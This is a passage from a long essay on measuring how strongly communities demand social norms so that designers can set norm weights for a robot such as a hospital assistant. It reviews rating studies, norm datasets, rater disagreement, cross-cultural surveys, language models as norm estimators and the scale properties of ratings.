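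Here $r$ is the correlation between the two groups of situations and $n$ is the number of situations in each, about 7.5. An $r$ of 0.83 gives a $\rho$ of about 0.39, and an $r$ of 0.92 gives about 0.61. The squares of these $\rho$ values imply that the ratings of the 37 behaviours in one situation would account for only about 15% to 37% of the variation in their ratings in another. The formula assumes that any two situations are equally alike, which isn't quite true, since a bus is more like an elevator than like a bar. Still, $\rho$ is the relevant correlation, even though it is lower than $r$, because a robot is always in one particular situation.

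Researchers have since used the method in many countries. Between 2000 and 2003, Michele Gelfand and her colleagues collected such ratings for their 33-nation study of how strict different cultures are. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate 15 behaviours in ten situations on a scale from 1 to 6. Each person rated a random selection of the 150 combinations, and each combination received about 5,560 ratings. Some societies were more permissive than others, but they ranked the combinations in a similar order.

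Some participants in the 2025 survey also chose the main problem that a disapproving person would have with each act, whether that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Whether people called an act vulgar depended mostly on the act itself. The situation and its combination with the act accounted for only 9% of the variation, compared with 60% for "inconsiderate" and 79% for "lacks sense". These percentages describe variation in people's reasons for disapproving, not in how appropriate they found the acts. But they suggest that a norm against vulgar acts could have roughly the same strength everywhere, while a norm against disturbing people needs a separate strength for each context. The second norm is probably more relevant to a hospital robot, which has many opportunities to make noise or get in the way but few to be vulgar.

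### Why appropriateness isn't quite strength

The surveys come closer to measuring norm strength than the generation and detection studies do, but their scale doesn't measure obligation. Its highest rating is "extremely appropriate", which doesn't mean "required". Drinking water has the highest average in the 2023 survey, although nobody demands that others do it. Eriksson and colleagues also left clearly obligatory behaviours out of that survey because they wanted behaviours that differ in how appropriate people find them. An engineer could use such ratings to estimate how strongly people object to an act, but not how strongly they would object to its omission.

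Low ratings are ambiguous too. Eriksson and colleagues found in 2025 that reading a newspaper at the movies mostly strikes people as senseless, but a community doesn't necessarily demand that its members act sensibly. A robot that treated low appropriateness as strong prohibition could neglect more important norms to avoid odd but harmless actions. Across the 150 combinations, appropriateness ratings also correlated at 0.84 with how common people thought the behaviour was. People may do what is appropriate more often, or they may infer that common behaviour must be acceptable. If they make that inference, their ratings don't separate demand from prevalence as Malle's definition requires.

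### Two large collections

Computer scientists have collected many more norms than psychologists, mostly to train language models. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) used one-sentence descriptions of 104,000 situations from online forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb for these situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They then filled in 365,000 sets of labels for the rules. The labels cover how good or bad the action is, how many people would probably agree, whether the action is legal, and how much cultural pressure people feel to do it or avoid it.

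The cultural pressure label is the closest to norm strength, and it doesn't simply follow the moral judgment. Workers labelled some actions as good or bad but left to individual discretion, and others as morally neutral but under strong pressure. So a researcher who asks "how bad is this?" can't assume the answers measure how strongly a community demands that people refrain from it.

Combining the labels makes them harder to interpret. For one of their graphs, Forbes and colleagues multiplied the moral judgment, from −2 to 2, by the level of agreement, from 0 to 4. On the resulting scale, a mildly bad action that everyone condemns scores −4, and so does a very bad action on which people are divided. A planner that used the product as a weight would penalize the two actions equally. Forbes and colleagues call such arithmetic on ordered labels an "abuse of notation" and use the graph only as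 an illustration.

The rules are also general on purpose. For example, the instructions favoured a rule against being selfish over one about sharing macaroni and cheese with a younger brother. This makes each rule useful in more situations but removes context that a robot would need.

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NormBank*, worked in the other direction, giving American crowd workers a behaviour and a setting and asking them to describe circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. The collection contains 155,000 norms covering 70,000 situations. It shows how details of a context combine. For example, it's typically okay for a waiter to drink soda, and okay for someone to drink soda while working, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. Someone who rated the role and the activity separately would miss the effect of combining them.

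NormBank's three labels show little about strength, and they mix what people are required to do with what they are likely to do. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what people will very probably do, so eating ice cream on a hot beach could get the same label as queueing for it. Accuracy is also a concern, because when other people checked a sample, a majority judged only 55% of the situations correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in background. For instance, one annotator knew of a Cambodian New Year tradition of honouring ancestors and another did not. Designers could still search NormBank for norms and exceptions they had overlooked, then ask their own community how strong these are.

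### Wording the question

None of these studies collected quite the ratings that a planner requires, so designers will have to write their own questions. One decision is whether to ask raters what they think or what their community demands. "How appropriate is it to talk here?" invites a personal opinion. In his later word studies, Malle asked about the community's demand instead. A nurse who finds a rule of silence pointless but knows that everyone else insists on it could answer the two questions very differently. The question about the community fits the definition of norm strength better, although people can be wrong about what others demand. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber address this problem by paying raters whose answers match the most common one. Asking both questions would reveal norms that most people enforce only because they think everyone else believes in them.

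Designers also have to choose whether to ask people about doing something or about not doing it. Malle and colleagues count omissions as actions, so "being quiet is prescribed" and "talking is prohibited" can both express the same norm. But people may not rate them as equally strong. In the recognition experiment, people were much better at telling a scene's own norms from those borrowed from other scenes when the norms were prescriptions. Ratings of prohibitions might therefore vary less between contexts simply because people find it harder to keep the contexts apart. If the norm base contains both versions, the robot will also count a single remark as two violations.

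To set weights for a planner, it would make sense to ask raters directly about the violation, for example, "How strongly would people here object if someone didn't answer the patient's question?" This would work for both prescriptions and prohibitions and let raters compare them on one scale. However, raters might start thinking about a particular offender and their excuses, which affect blame rather than the strength of the norm.

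The person or machine performing the action matters too. Participants in the generation study imagined themselves in human roles, such as a farm worker. Price and Bouffard's list of behaviours includes kissing, crying and belching, which few robots do, but not recording video or blocking a corridor. Designers should probably ask raters about a robot explicitly, since people sometimes judge robots and humans differently. However, raters who have plenty of experience with nurses but have never encountered a hospital robot may be guessing about the robot.

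Finally, raters can answer in words or in numbers. Numbers allow fine gradations, but each rater has to decide what a 7 means. The ten-term scale uses familiar words whose order raters agree on, but it has only five levels on each side. If raters call two conflicting norms "required", the robot can't tell which is stronger, and a mistake would be worst in a conflict between strong norms.

Malle and colleagues suggest using the words as prompts when collecting norms, for instance by asking people to list everything that is "required" in a context and then everything that is "suggested". This might not separate strong norms from weak ones very well, because the pattern of results was consistent when the researchers repeated the generation study with "should", "obligated" and "required" as prompts. It seems safer to show raters a norm and let them pick the word that fits.

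### Whether "unacceptable" always means the same strength

Using words as answers depends on whether the words keep the same meaning when people apply them to different acts, which Malle left open. Suppose raters call it "unacceptable" for a robot to make a rude remark to a patient or to run over a patient's foot. If the designers replace the word with its average rating, both norms get a strength of 7.31, and a robot that has to break one of them has no basis for choosing the remark.

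This would happen if people use the word relative to the kind of act, so that it means "unacceptable for a remark" in one case and "unacceptable for a collision" in the other. They might instead save "forbidden" for the collision, which would avoid the problem. Nobody seems to have tested which they do, but people interpret words like "likely" as different probabilities for mild and severe events, which gives some reason to expect the relative use.

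Numerical ratings have the same problem. In the 2023 survey, the bottom of the scale was labelled "extremely inappropriate in this situation". Spitting averaged 1.36 and fighting 0.71, a gap of 0.65 points on a nine-point range, though most people presumably think fighting is much worse. Perhaps respondents had used most of the scale for ordinary bad manners and had little room left for violence.

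Researchers could test this directly with little effort. Raters would choose a word for each of several dozen norms, some about manners and some about injury. The researchers would then pair norms about manners with norms about injury that the rater had given the same word, and ask which would be worse to violate. If "unacceptable" has one fixed strength, raters should pick the norm about injury about half the time. If they nearly always pick it, designers will need a separate number for "unacceptable" in each domain. Designers could also include a few reference norms, such as the one against hitting someone, in every questionnaire to remind people rating rules about noise how serious a violation can be.

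### What a single weight would lose

The table below shows what could go wrong if a designer stored only one strength for each norm in a nurse-assistant robot, ignoring the contexts. **All of its values are invented**, on a scale from −1 (strongest prohibition) to +1 (strongest prescription).

| Action | Patient's room, patient asleep | Patient's room, patient asking questions | Staff break room | Average |
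|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be quiet | +0.9 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Announce yourself on entering | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Keep to the delivery schedule | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Suppose the robot brings medication to a sleeping patient and, for simplicity, uses the size of each value as the norm's weight. Announcing itself would violate a norm with a weight of 0.9, and staying quiet would violate one with a weight of 0.2, so the robot enters silently. If it used the averages instead, the weights would be 0.1 and 0.3, so it would announce itself and wake the patient.

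Then a patient who is awake asks the robot a question, and answering would make it late. In this context, being quiet has a negative value because silence is prohibited. The penalty is 0.6 for ignoring the patient and 0.4 for being late, so the robot stops to answer. With the averages, being quiet is weakly prescribed, so the robot drives on without answering because that keeps it both quiet and on time.

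Other ways of choosing a single value also fail. If the designer keeps the strongest value for each norm, being quiet gets +0.9 everywhere and the robot never answers anyone. A single value works only for the delivery schedule, which has the same strength in every context.

Filling in the whole table takes more raters. Malle and colleagues suggest starting with about a dozen contexts. With ten norms in each context and 50 ratings per norm (roughly the number per combination in the 2023 survey), designers would need 6,000 ratings, or 120 people giving 50 each, as participants in that survey did. Distinguishing three variants of every context, such as a patient who is alone, with a doctor or with a visitor, raises the number of people to 360. Many wards have fewer staff, so the designers would have to recruit patients, people from other hospitals or strangers online.

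## Deciding whose ratings count

A norm base usually holds one strength for each norm in each context, normally an average of people's ratings. This average can be very precise even when the raters disagree, so designers who use it have to find out how much they disagree and decide how the robot should handle the disagreement.

### How far apart two raters are

"Suggested" averaged 5.36 on the ten-term scale and "encouraged" averaged 6.31, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. It would be easy to conclude that people agree that "encouraged" is stronger. But the intervals also let us work out how much individuals differed. Malle split 190 raters between prescriptions and prohibitions, so about 95 people rated each word. Both intervals extend 0.43 points either side of the mean, which gives a standard deviation of

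$$SD = \frac{0.43 \times \sqrt{95}}{1.96} \approx 2.1$$

Individual ratings therefore varied by about twice the difference between the two words. Suppose the ratings follow a normal distribution, and we compare one random person's rating of "suggested" with another's rating of "encouraged". The difference has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 2.1 \approx 3.0$. The probability that "suggested" comes out higher is

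$$\Phi\left(\frac{-0.95}{3.0}\right) \approx 0.38$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point. Raters could only give whole numbers, so in practice "suggested" would be higher in about 32% of pairs and tied in another 12%. Some of this is just people using the numbers differently, and one person rating both words would probably reverse them less often. Words further apart cause much less trouble. "Suggested" would beat "required" in only about 2% of pairs.

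Recruiting more people would let more words count as distinct levels, but it wouldn't change the 38%. With 9,500 raters per word, two words whose averages differed by only 0.1 would have separate intervals. But if one random person rated each word, the weaker word would still get the higher rating about 49% of the time.

Ratings of specific norms vary about as much. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) gives standard errors for the American survey of 37 behaviours in 15 situations. The median standard error is 0.32 with about 40 ratings per combination of behaviour and situation, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 on the scale from 0 to 9. The largest is 0.53, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.4 if 40 people rated that combination too. Random ratings would have a standard deviation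 of only 2.9, so the people who rated that combination had probably gathered at opposite ends of the scale.

### Dropping the raters who disagree

Malle's rule was to drop people whose ratings correlated negatively with the group's, which removed 3% to 15% of the raters in each group. For the permission words, dropping 22 of 186 people raised the average correlation between an individual's ratings and the group's from .51 to .63.

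From the average correlations before and after the exclusion, we can estimate that the 13 people dropped from the prohibition ratings in Study 2 had an average correlation of about −.9, assuming the other raters' correlations hardly changed when these people were removed. The 13 had almost certainly read the scale backwards, so removing them was right.

The 15 people dropped from the prescription ratings in Study 3 had an average correlation of about −.35, which is harder to interpret. Someone who clicks at random on 12 words will usually get a correlation within .3 of zero, equally likely to be positive or negative. Among random clickers with negative correlations, the average would be about −.24. So many of the 15 may have clicked at random, while a few may have reversed the scale or sincerely disagreed. If so, the rule removed only half of the random clickers and left a similar number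 in the data.

Excluding raters whose ratings correlate negatively with the group's probably does little harm for deontic words, because a person who thinks "suggested" is stronger than "required" has most likely misunderstood something. But people can disagree about the strength of a norm without misunderstanding anything. Suppose most raters on a ward think quiet at night matters most, and a few frightened patients think the robot should talk to anyone who is awake. Those patients' ratings could easily correlate negatively with the group's, and the rule would delete them. Malle suggests that his scale could help explain moral disagreements by showing that one person assigns a norm more strength than another does, but that would only work if researchers kept the ratings of people who disagree.

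It's safer to test attention in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In their survey of 90 societies, Eriksson and colleagues told participants to tick two particular boxes to show they had read the question. Only 15,599 of 25,422 people passed the attention checks, though the main results were similar when the others were excluded. The pass rate varied widely between societies, so even a neutral check can remove far more people from one community than from another. Designers could also repeat a few questions later in the questionnaire, because people who sincerely disagree with the majority should give roughly the same answer twice, while people clicking at random usually won't.

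### A household robot in two countries

The most direct evidence on whether different communities want different things from a robot comes from *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, by Li, Milani and colleagues. They wrote 15 scenarios in which a household robot faces competing norms, and varied details such as the severity of the consequences. Participants rated each of the robot's two or three options from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). After removing people who didn't finish, answered implausibly fast or failed an attention check, the researchers had 301 participants in the United States and 435 in China.

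The last column of this table gives the share of the variation in ratings that is due to the difference between the two countries.

| What the robot does | US mean (SD) | China mean (SD) | Due to country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about a guest's possible food allergy | 1.66 (0.98) | 4.21 (1.87) | 39.0% |
| Interrupts the dinner to warn everyone | 4.49 (2.03) | 3.56 (1.75) | 5.7% |
| Judges an outfit honestly | 5.40 (1.60) | 4.69 (1.53) | 4.8% |
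| Judges an outfit tactfully | 3.94 (2.00) | 5.14 (1.57) | 10.0% |
| Enters the bathroom at once in an emergency | 5.35 (1.86) | 4.56 (1.96) | 3.9% |
| Knocks on the bathroom door first | 4.32 (2.00) | 4.79 (1.77) | 1.5% |
| Looks up payment details without asking | 3.72 (1.98) | 4.47 (1.79) | 3.7% |

The American and Chinese participants preferred different actions in two scenarios. If a fire broke out or a pipe burst while the owner was in the bathroom, the Americans wanted the robot to go straight in, while the Chinese participants narrowly preferred that it knock. The Americans also wanted the robot to give an honest opinion of an outfit, while the Chinese participants preferred tact. The two groups agreed in other scenarios. Both wanted the robot to warn only the host about the allergy and to ask before using stored payment details.

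The countries also differed in which parts of the context mattered. Chinese participants wanted tact for the owner and the owner's friends but honesty for strangers, whereas relationship to the owner made no significant difference to the Americans. So a designer can't always adapt one country's norm base for another by changing only the weights, because the Chinese version might need separate entries for friends and strangers where the American version needs only one.

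Some of these differences may have little to do with culture. The American sample was older (a mean age of 40.6, against 30.9) and had a higher share of men, and older people may prefer different things. Li and colleagues also reported only the six scenarios with the most informative findings, so the typical difference across all 15 is probably smaller. For the allergy scenario, they point out that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously. If so, the two groups may hold the same norm about protecting guests but disagree about how much danger the guest is in. A designer should tell raters how dangerous the situation is before asking about the norm.

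The ratings also don't measure norm strength, because participants judged actions in a conflict rather than each competing norm separately. The ratings would be more useful for checking a finished robot. If its norm weights make it knock during a fire when its American owners want it to come in, the weights are wrong.

### Differences within a country

Except in the allergy row, country accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in any row of the table. If we picked one American and one Chinese participant at random, the American would be keener on the robot entering the bathroom about 61% of the time, only a little above the 50% we would expect if country made no difference.

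The 90-society survey allows a similar estimate on a much larger scale. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, calculate that about a fifth of the variance between societies' average ratings is noise from the choice of participants. The median average rests on 54 ratings. Noise in an average equals the variance among individuals divided by the number of raters. If we set the variance between the averages to 1, the variance among individuals in the same society is therefore about 54 × 0.2 = 10.8, and the real variance between societies is 0.8. The share of all individual variation that lies between societies is

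$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 10.8} \approx 7\%$$

This comparison is rough, because each average was based on anywhere from 1 to 217 ratings, and some of the variation among individuals comes from careless answers. Still, two neighbours seem likely to disagree about an everyday norm almost as much as two people from different countries. The survey may even understate disagreement within a society, because its participants were mostly students and had an average age of 27, whereas many people on a hospital ward are in their eighties.

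Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, also found that people in the same country don't all judge a situation the same way. Their participants agreed less about situations set in their own country than about situations set elsewhere. Perhaps people know the exceptions to their own country's norms and rely on stereotypes about other countries.

Differences between countries follow patterns that a designer could use. Li and colleagues suggest giving social norms more strength in a robot for Chinese users, at least for cases like entering a bathroom or walking down a hallway. But a single strictness setting for each country would fail. In the 2025 survey, societies that put protecting individuals ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, yet less permissive about inconsiderate behaviour, so a robot moving to such a society would have to relax some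 norms and tighten others.

In *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) predict norms from the types of moral concern a behaviour raises and each society's sensitivity to them. Their model accounts for 76% of the variance in norms about 19 morally contentious behaviours in 42 societies. A similar model might provide starting values for a country where nobody has collected ratings, though it would still miss disagreement among the people there.

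### Combining two camps

Suppose a hospital robot measures patients' blood pressure at six in the morning, and its designers ask 100 people to rate the strength of the norm against waking a sleeping patient on a scale from 1 to 11. Of these, 55 people answer 3 and 45 answer 10. Nearly everyone gives the competing norm, to do the check on time, a 5. In this invented example, much depends on how the designers combine the ratings.

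| Method | Strength of "don't wake the patient" | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.15 | Lets the patient sleep |
| Median | 3 | Wakes the patient |
| Separate norm base for each camp | 3 or 10 | Depends on the camp |
| Keeping all the ratings | 3 from 55 people, 10 from 45 | Depends on a further rule |

The mean reflects how strongly the 45 people feel, which seems fair if waking a patient really upsets them that much. But nobody gave a rating close to 6. The mean also depends on whom the designers happened to recruit, and people can shift it by exaggerating. In the allergy scenario, pooling Li and colleagues' two samples gives an average of 3.2 for saying nothing, but the average would be lower if they had recruited as many Americans as Chinese.

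Exaggeration has much less effect on the median. If all 45 people raised their rating from 10 to 11, the median would stay at 3. However, the median does not reflect the minority's strong feelings, and it is unstable when the camps are nearly equal in size. If six people moved from the first camp to the second, the median would jump from 3 to 10, while the mean would only rise from 6.15 to 6.57.

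Separate norm bases work well when the camps match groups that the robot can tell apart. If the 45 people all work in a hospice and the other 55 on a surgical ward, for example, each robot could follow the norms of its own workplace. If the split is between light and heavy sleepers who share rooms, the robot would need to know each patient's preference. Smaller groups also make the averages less precise. With a standard deviation of 2.1, an average from 20 raters has a margin of error of about 0.9 points.

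Before splitting a norm base, designers should check how much of the disagreement the split would remove. Country accounts for 39% of the variation for the allergy norm but only 1.5% for knocking on the bathroom door, so separate versions for the United States and China would help substantially with the first and hardly at all with the second. Age, ward or religion might matter more than nationality, but nobody seems to have compared them for norms that a robot has to follow.

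Keeping all the ratings preserves the most information. Malle and colleagues' 2020 format lets the robot store norm strength as an interval, but an interval from 3 to 10 would suggest that the true value is probably somewhere in the middle, where nobody rated it. Storing the number of people who gave each rating avoids this problem. The robot still needs a rule for acting on a split, and a sensible one would be to ask when the split is deep. It could check with a nurse the evening before or ask the patient at bedtime. When there is no time to ask, the robot has to use one of the other methods, which the designers should choose in advance.

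### Language models as raters

Human ratings are expensive to collect, and language models can answer questions about norms for almost nothing. Strimling and colleagues tested whether models could predict the average ratings for all 555 combinations in the American survey. For each combination, they asked each model five times what average rating Americans would give, then averaged its answers.

Estimates from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, accounted for 89% of the variance in the average human ratings and were off by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants were further from the averages. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did better than at least 96% of participants. But the comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average while the participants were only giving their own ratings.

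GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating roughly as well as a survey of five or six Americans would. With a standard deviation of 2, the average of $n$ people's ratings typically misses the true average by about $1.6/\sqrt{n}$ points, which equals GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 when $n$ is between 5 and 6. This is impressive for a model, but a survey of 50 people would be much more accurate, typically missing by only 0.23 points.

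*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* reports a fairer test, in which 320 people also had to estimate the averages. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Combining different models' estimates improved accuracy very little because the models made similar mistakes, while combining people's estimates helped dramatically because their mistakes differed. Mixtures of human and model estimates were substantially more accurate than either alone.

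Some of the shared mistakes concern things a robot might do. Americans gave mumbling at the movies an average rating of 4.00, and the estimates from all four models that Strimling and colleagues tested were between 2 and 3 points too low. The researchers suggest that the models associated mumbling with bad manners and didn't account for its being the least disruptive way to talk in a cinema. A robot that relied on the models might treat speaking quietly as inappropriate in places where it is the polite option. Three of the four also underrated reading in church, perhaps because they didn't account for hymns and prayers. Across all the combinations, the errors of any two models correlated at .29 to .60, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

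Models do much worse at predicting how societies differ. In their 2026 paper, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings in the 90-society survey. The models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the actual ratings did. For a typical combination of behaviour and situation, the estimates correlated at only .23 to .33 with the societies' actual ratings. Asking in the local language helped a little. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave answers second closest to its estimates for that country.

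The models did best on kissing and flirting, which are irrelevant to a hospital robot's work. For talking, GPT-5's correlation was only .07, so it could barely predict which societies are more accepting of conversation in a given place. Newer models may do better, but designers would have to check this against human ratings from the community in question.

A more basic limitation is that these studies tested models as raters of average appropriateness, which leaves out how strongly a community demands something and how its members disagree. A model could still draft a list of norms for people to rate, or flag averages that look odd. If a ward has only a handful of raters, counting a model's estimate as a few extra people might improve the averages. But the patients and nurses would then have less say over a robot they have to live with, and more accurate averages wouldn't make up for that.

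### When the community is wrong

This approach assumes that a robot should do what its community demands. Some philosophers of technology object that existing norms can be biased, unjust or out of date, and that a robot that follows them will help preserve them. Racial segregation, for example, was once a strongly demanded norm in much of the United States. A careful survey of white residents at the time would have produced a high rating for it, and a robot with the matching weight would have enforced it. More raters and narrower confidence intervals would only have made the robot enforce segregation more consistently.

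Less extreme bias also matters. If most raters on a ward come from families who visit one or two at a time, they may rate crowding a patient's room as a serious violation. A robot that uses their ratings could then ask some relatives to leave, treating families with a different custom as rule-breakers. Taking the majority's rating makes this worse, and so does dropping raters who disagree with the group.

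People asked what their community demands can also misjudge what its members support. Psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many college students privately disliked the heavy drinking on campus but thought their friends were comfortable with it. Students like these would report a strong norm that few of them supported. If a robot acted on that norm, they would have one more reason to believe that everyone else agreed with it.

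Ratings can also go out of date, though usually slowly. Eriksson and colleagues compared their 2025 results with ratings from 20 years earlier in 22 societies and found that most everyday norms had changed little. The average rating for crying rose by 0.56 on the six-point scale, and it rose in every society, while the average for flirting fell by 0.34. But when COVID-19 arrived, many people stopped shaking hands within weeks, and a robot using the previous year's ratings would have kept offering handshakes.

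One can reply that measuring a norm doesn't commit anyone to following it. A designer who learns that people on a ward strongly support an unfair norm can leave it out, limit its weight or add a rule against discrimination that no rating can outweigh. Without ratings, the designer would have to rely on personal assumptions, which may be just as biased and are harder for others to inspect. Ratings that keep disagreement visible can also show which groups object to a norm.

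This is a good reply, but it gives the designer a lot of power. Someone who removes every norm they dislike is deciding how other people should live, and survey numbers can make that choice look more objective than it is. The designer should at least record which ratings they changed and why, and show this record to the patients and staff before the robot starts work.

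## Working out what the numbers mean

Suppose a ward has decided whose ratings count, and the raters have scored three violations: 2 for delivering medication late, 5 for ignoring a patient's question and 8 for waking a sleeping patient. A computer can add, multiply and average these scores, just as it can with house numbers, but which results are meaningful depends on what the scores measure.

### Stretching and shifting the ratings

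One way to find out is to change every rating by the same rule and see which statements about the norms stay true.

| Statement | Original (2, 5, 8) | Doubled (4, 10, 16) | 5 added (7, 10, 13) | Square roots (1.4, 2.2, 2.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking the patient is worse than being late | True | True | True | True |
| The step from late to ignoring equals the step from ignoring to waking | True | True | True | False |
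| Waking the patient is four times as bad as being late | True | True | False | False |
| Waking the patient is worse than the other two together | True | True | False | False |

If the raters only put the violations in order, the square roots represent their opinion as well as the original numbers do, and we can trust only the first statement. Such numbers form an ordinal scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the distances are comparable too. We may multiply all the numbers by a positive constant or add a constant to them, but not shrink the distances at one end more than at the other. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the thing measured, so we may only multiply, and all four statements hold. The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed these types of scale in a 1946 paper. According to *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis* (2024), that paper is the source of the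 common belief that researchers shouldn't analyse ordinal data as if the distances were known.

A robot choosing between two single violations needs only the order. In every column, being late is less bad than waking the patient.

Adding up the ratings of violated norms requires more than an interval scale. With the original ratings, the total is 8 for waking the patient and 7 for being late and ignoring a question. Adding 5 to each rating changes the totals to 13 and 17, so the robot should now wake the patient. The totals switch order because the extra 5 counts once for the first plan and twice for the second. If both plans broke the same number of norms, the additions would cancel out and an interval scale would be enough.

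Risks cause a similar problem. A 30% chance of waking the patient has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which is more than the penalty of 2 for certainly being late. Adding 5 to the ratings changes the expected penalty to 0.3 × 13 = 3.9, which is less than the new penalty of 7 for being late. This second comparison is wrong because it still assigns 0 to the 70% chance that the patient stays asleep. If "no violation" had also moved up to 5, the risky plan would have an expected penalty of 3.9 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.4 and would still be worse. An interval scale can therefore handle risks, provided someone has measured where "no violation" lies on it. Subtracting that value from every rating then gives a ratio scale.

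Even averaging ratings requires the distances between them to be comparable. In the blood pressure example, 55 ratings of 3 and 45 ratings of 10 gave a mean of 6.15, which was higher than the competing norm's 5. But if the ratings are only ordinal, we could replace every 10 with a 7 without changing the order of anyone's ratings. The mean would then fall to 4.8 and the robot would wake the patient, although the median would still be 3.

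The choice of scale type can also change a study's conclusion. Kupfer and colleagues tested whether intent matters more for some kinds of wrongdoing than for others, and found no significant difference. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) reanalyzed their data, treating the ratings as ordinal, and found a significant difference.

### The spacing of the ten words

On the ten-term scale, "encouraged" is about one point stronger than "suggested", and "called for" is about one point stronger than "encouraged". Malle leaves open whether these two steps are equal. They may well be unequal, because when every point on a scale has a verbal label, the distances between points depend on how people understand the labels. Grammar doesn't settle the matter either. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz studied which modifiers moral adjectives accept, such as "perfectly" and "slightly",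 and concluded that the boundedness of these adjectives fits both interval and ratio scales.

The points on the rating scale may not be evenly spaced. On the 10-point scale, the confidence intervals for "barred" and "forbidden" overlapped slightly, and this crowding led Malle to extend the scale to 11 points. If the top of the 10-point scale was compressed, a one-point step between strong words stood for a bigger difference in strength than a one-point step between weak ones. The two words separated on the 11-point scale, which shows that people could tell them apart but not that the steps had become equal.

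The scale doesn't have a true zero, because its lowest point in Study 4 meant that the community wants something "a little bit". The rating of "required" is 1.9 times that of "suggested" if we measure from 0, and 2.1 times if we measure from 1. We can't tell from either ratio how much stronger the demand is, because nobody in Study 4 rated an action that the community doesn't care about.

### Joining prescriptions to prohibitions

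Putting prescriptions and prohibitions on one scale from −1 to +1 requires a shared zero and a shared unit. Malle measured neither, since each rater judged only one kind of norm and the two groups answered different questions. In Study 2, the top of the scale was "very strongly prescribed" for one group and "completely prohibited" for the other, so the two sets of ratings may have different zeros and units.

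The zero point would be the easier problem to fix. In Study 2, neutral words such as "optional" appeared in both lists, so one could compare how each group rated them. Study 4 dropped those words, and the separate ratings of permission words from Study 3 can't replace them.

A shared zero still wouldn't show that one step of prescription equals one step of prohibition, and research on related judgments gives some reason to doubt it. *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, by Tan, Anderson and Basu, reports four experiments with 1,617 people that compared pairs of agents who had done similar things on different scales. Scale had more effect on how responsible people held the agents when the acts were good than when they were bad. Praise isn't the same as prescription, but the finding suggests that people's judgments of good and bad acts can use different units.

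The examples in the design papers don't fit the ratings very well either. Dividing the ratings by 11 would give "suggested", the weakest prescription on the ten-term scale, a weight of 0.49, well above the 0.3 that Malle and colleagues propose for efficiency.

The most direct remedy is to ask the same people to compare a neglected duty with a broken prohibition. Criminologists have used this kind of comparison for nearly a century.

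### Thurstone's students and their crimes

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone set out to measure how serious people think different crimes are. He paired each of 19 offences, including homicide, forgery, smuggling and vagrancy, with every other. For each of the 171 pairs, 266 students at the University of Chicago underlined the more serious offence, guessing if they were unsure.

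His idea was to turn agreement into distance. If 90% of people think A is worse than B and only 55% think B is worse than C, then A and B are further apart. To say how much further, he assumed that the perceived seriousness of each offence varies around a typical value according to a normal distribution. If $k$ and $a$ are the typical values of two offences, and $s_k$ and $s_a$ are their spreads, the share of people who find the first worse should be

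$$P(k \text{ worse than } a) = \Phi\left(\frac{k - a}{\sqrt{s_k^2 + s_a^2}}\right)$$

If the spreads are equal, 90% corresponds to a distance of 1.28 units and 55% to 0.13, so the gap between A and B is about ten times the gap between B and C.

Thurstone placed all the offences by assuming equal spreads, then estimated each spread separately and tried to predict the original answers. Seduction, then a crime, had a value of 2.273 and a spread of 0.438, while forgery had a value of 1.562 and a spread of 0.613. The formula gives 0.94, which predicts that 83% of students would call seduction worse, and 82% did. Other predictions were sometimes off by 6 or 7 percentage points, occasionally by 8 or 9. The order of the top two offences also depended on the method. In a direct comparison, 56% thought homicide worse than rape, but rape ranked higher once Thurstone included the comparisons with all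 the other offences.

So he had a reasonable case for an interval scale. He didn't have a ratio scale, because he put the zero at vagrancy only to avoid negative numbers, and vagrancy was presumably still somewhat serious. He deliberately left the numbers off his chart.

He also acknowledged that the theory describes one person who judges the same pair many times and doesn't always give the same answer, whereas his data came from 266 students who judged each pair once. His unit of seriousness therefore partly measures how much the students disagreed with each other. Researchers still use the method. In *Measuring Perceptions of Crime Severity* (Shao and Crano, 2026), for example, 227 people compared nine offences.

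### How many thefts make a murder

Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang wanted an index of delinquency that would count serious offences more heavily than petty ones. For *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), nearly 800 students, police officers and juvenile court judges in Pennsylvania rated the seriousness of 141 offences. Sellin and Wolfgang compared an ordinary category scale with magnitude estimation, in which raters judge each offence against a standard and may use any positive number. They preferred magnitude estimation for their index because its averages seemed to have a clearer meaning.

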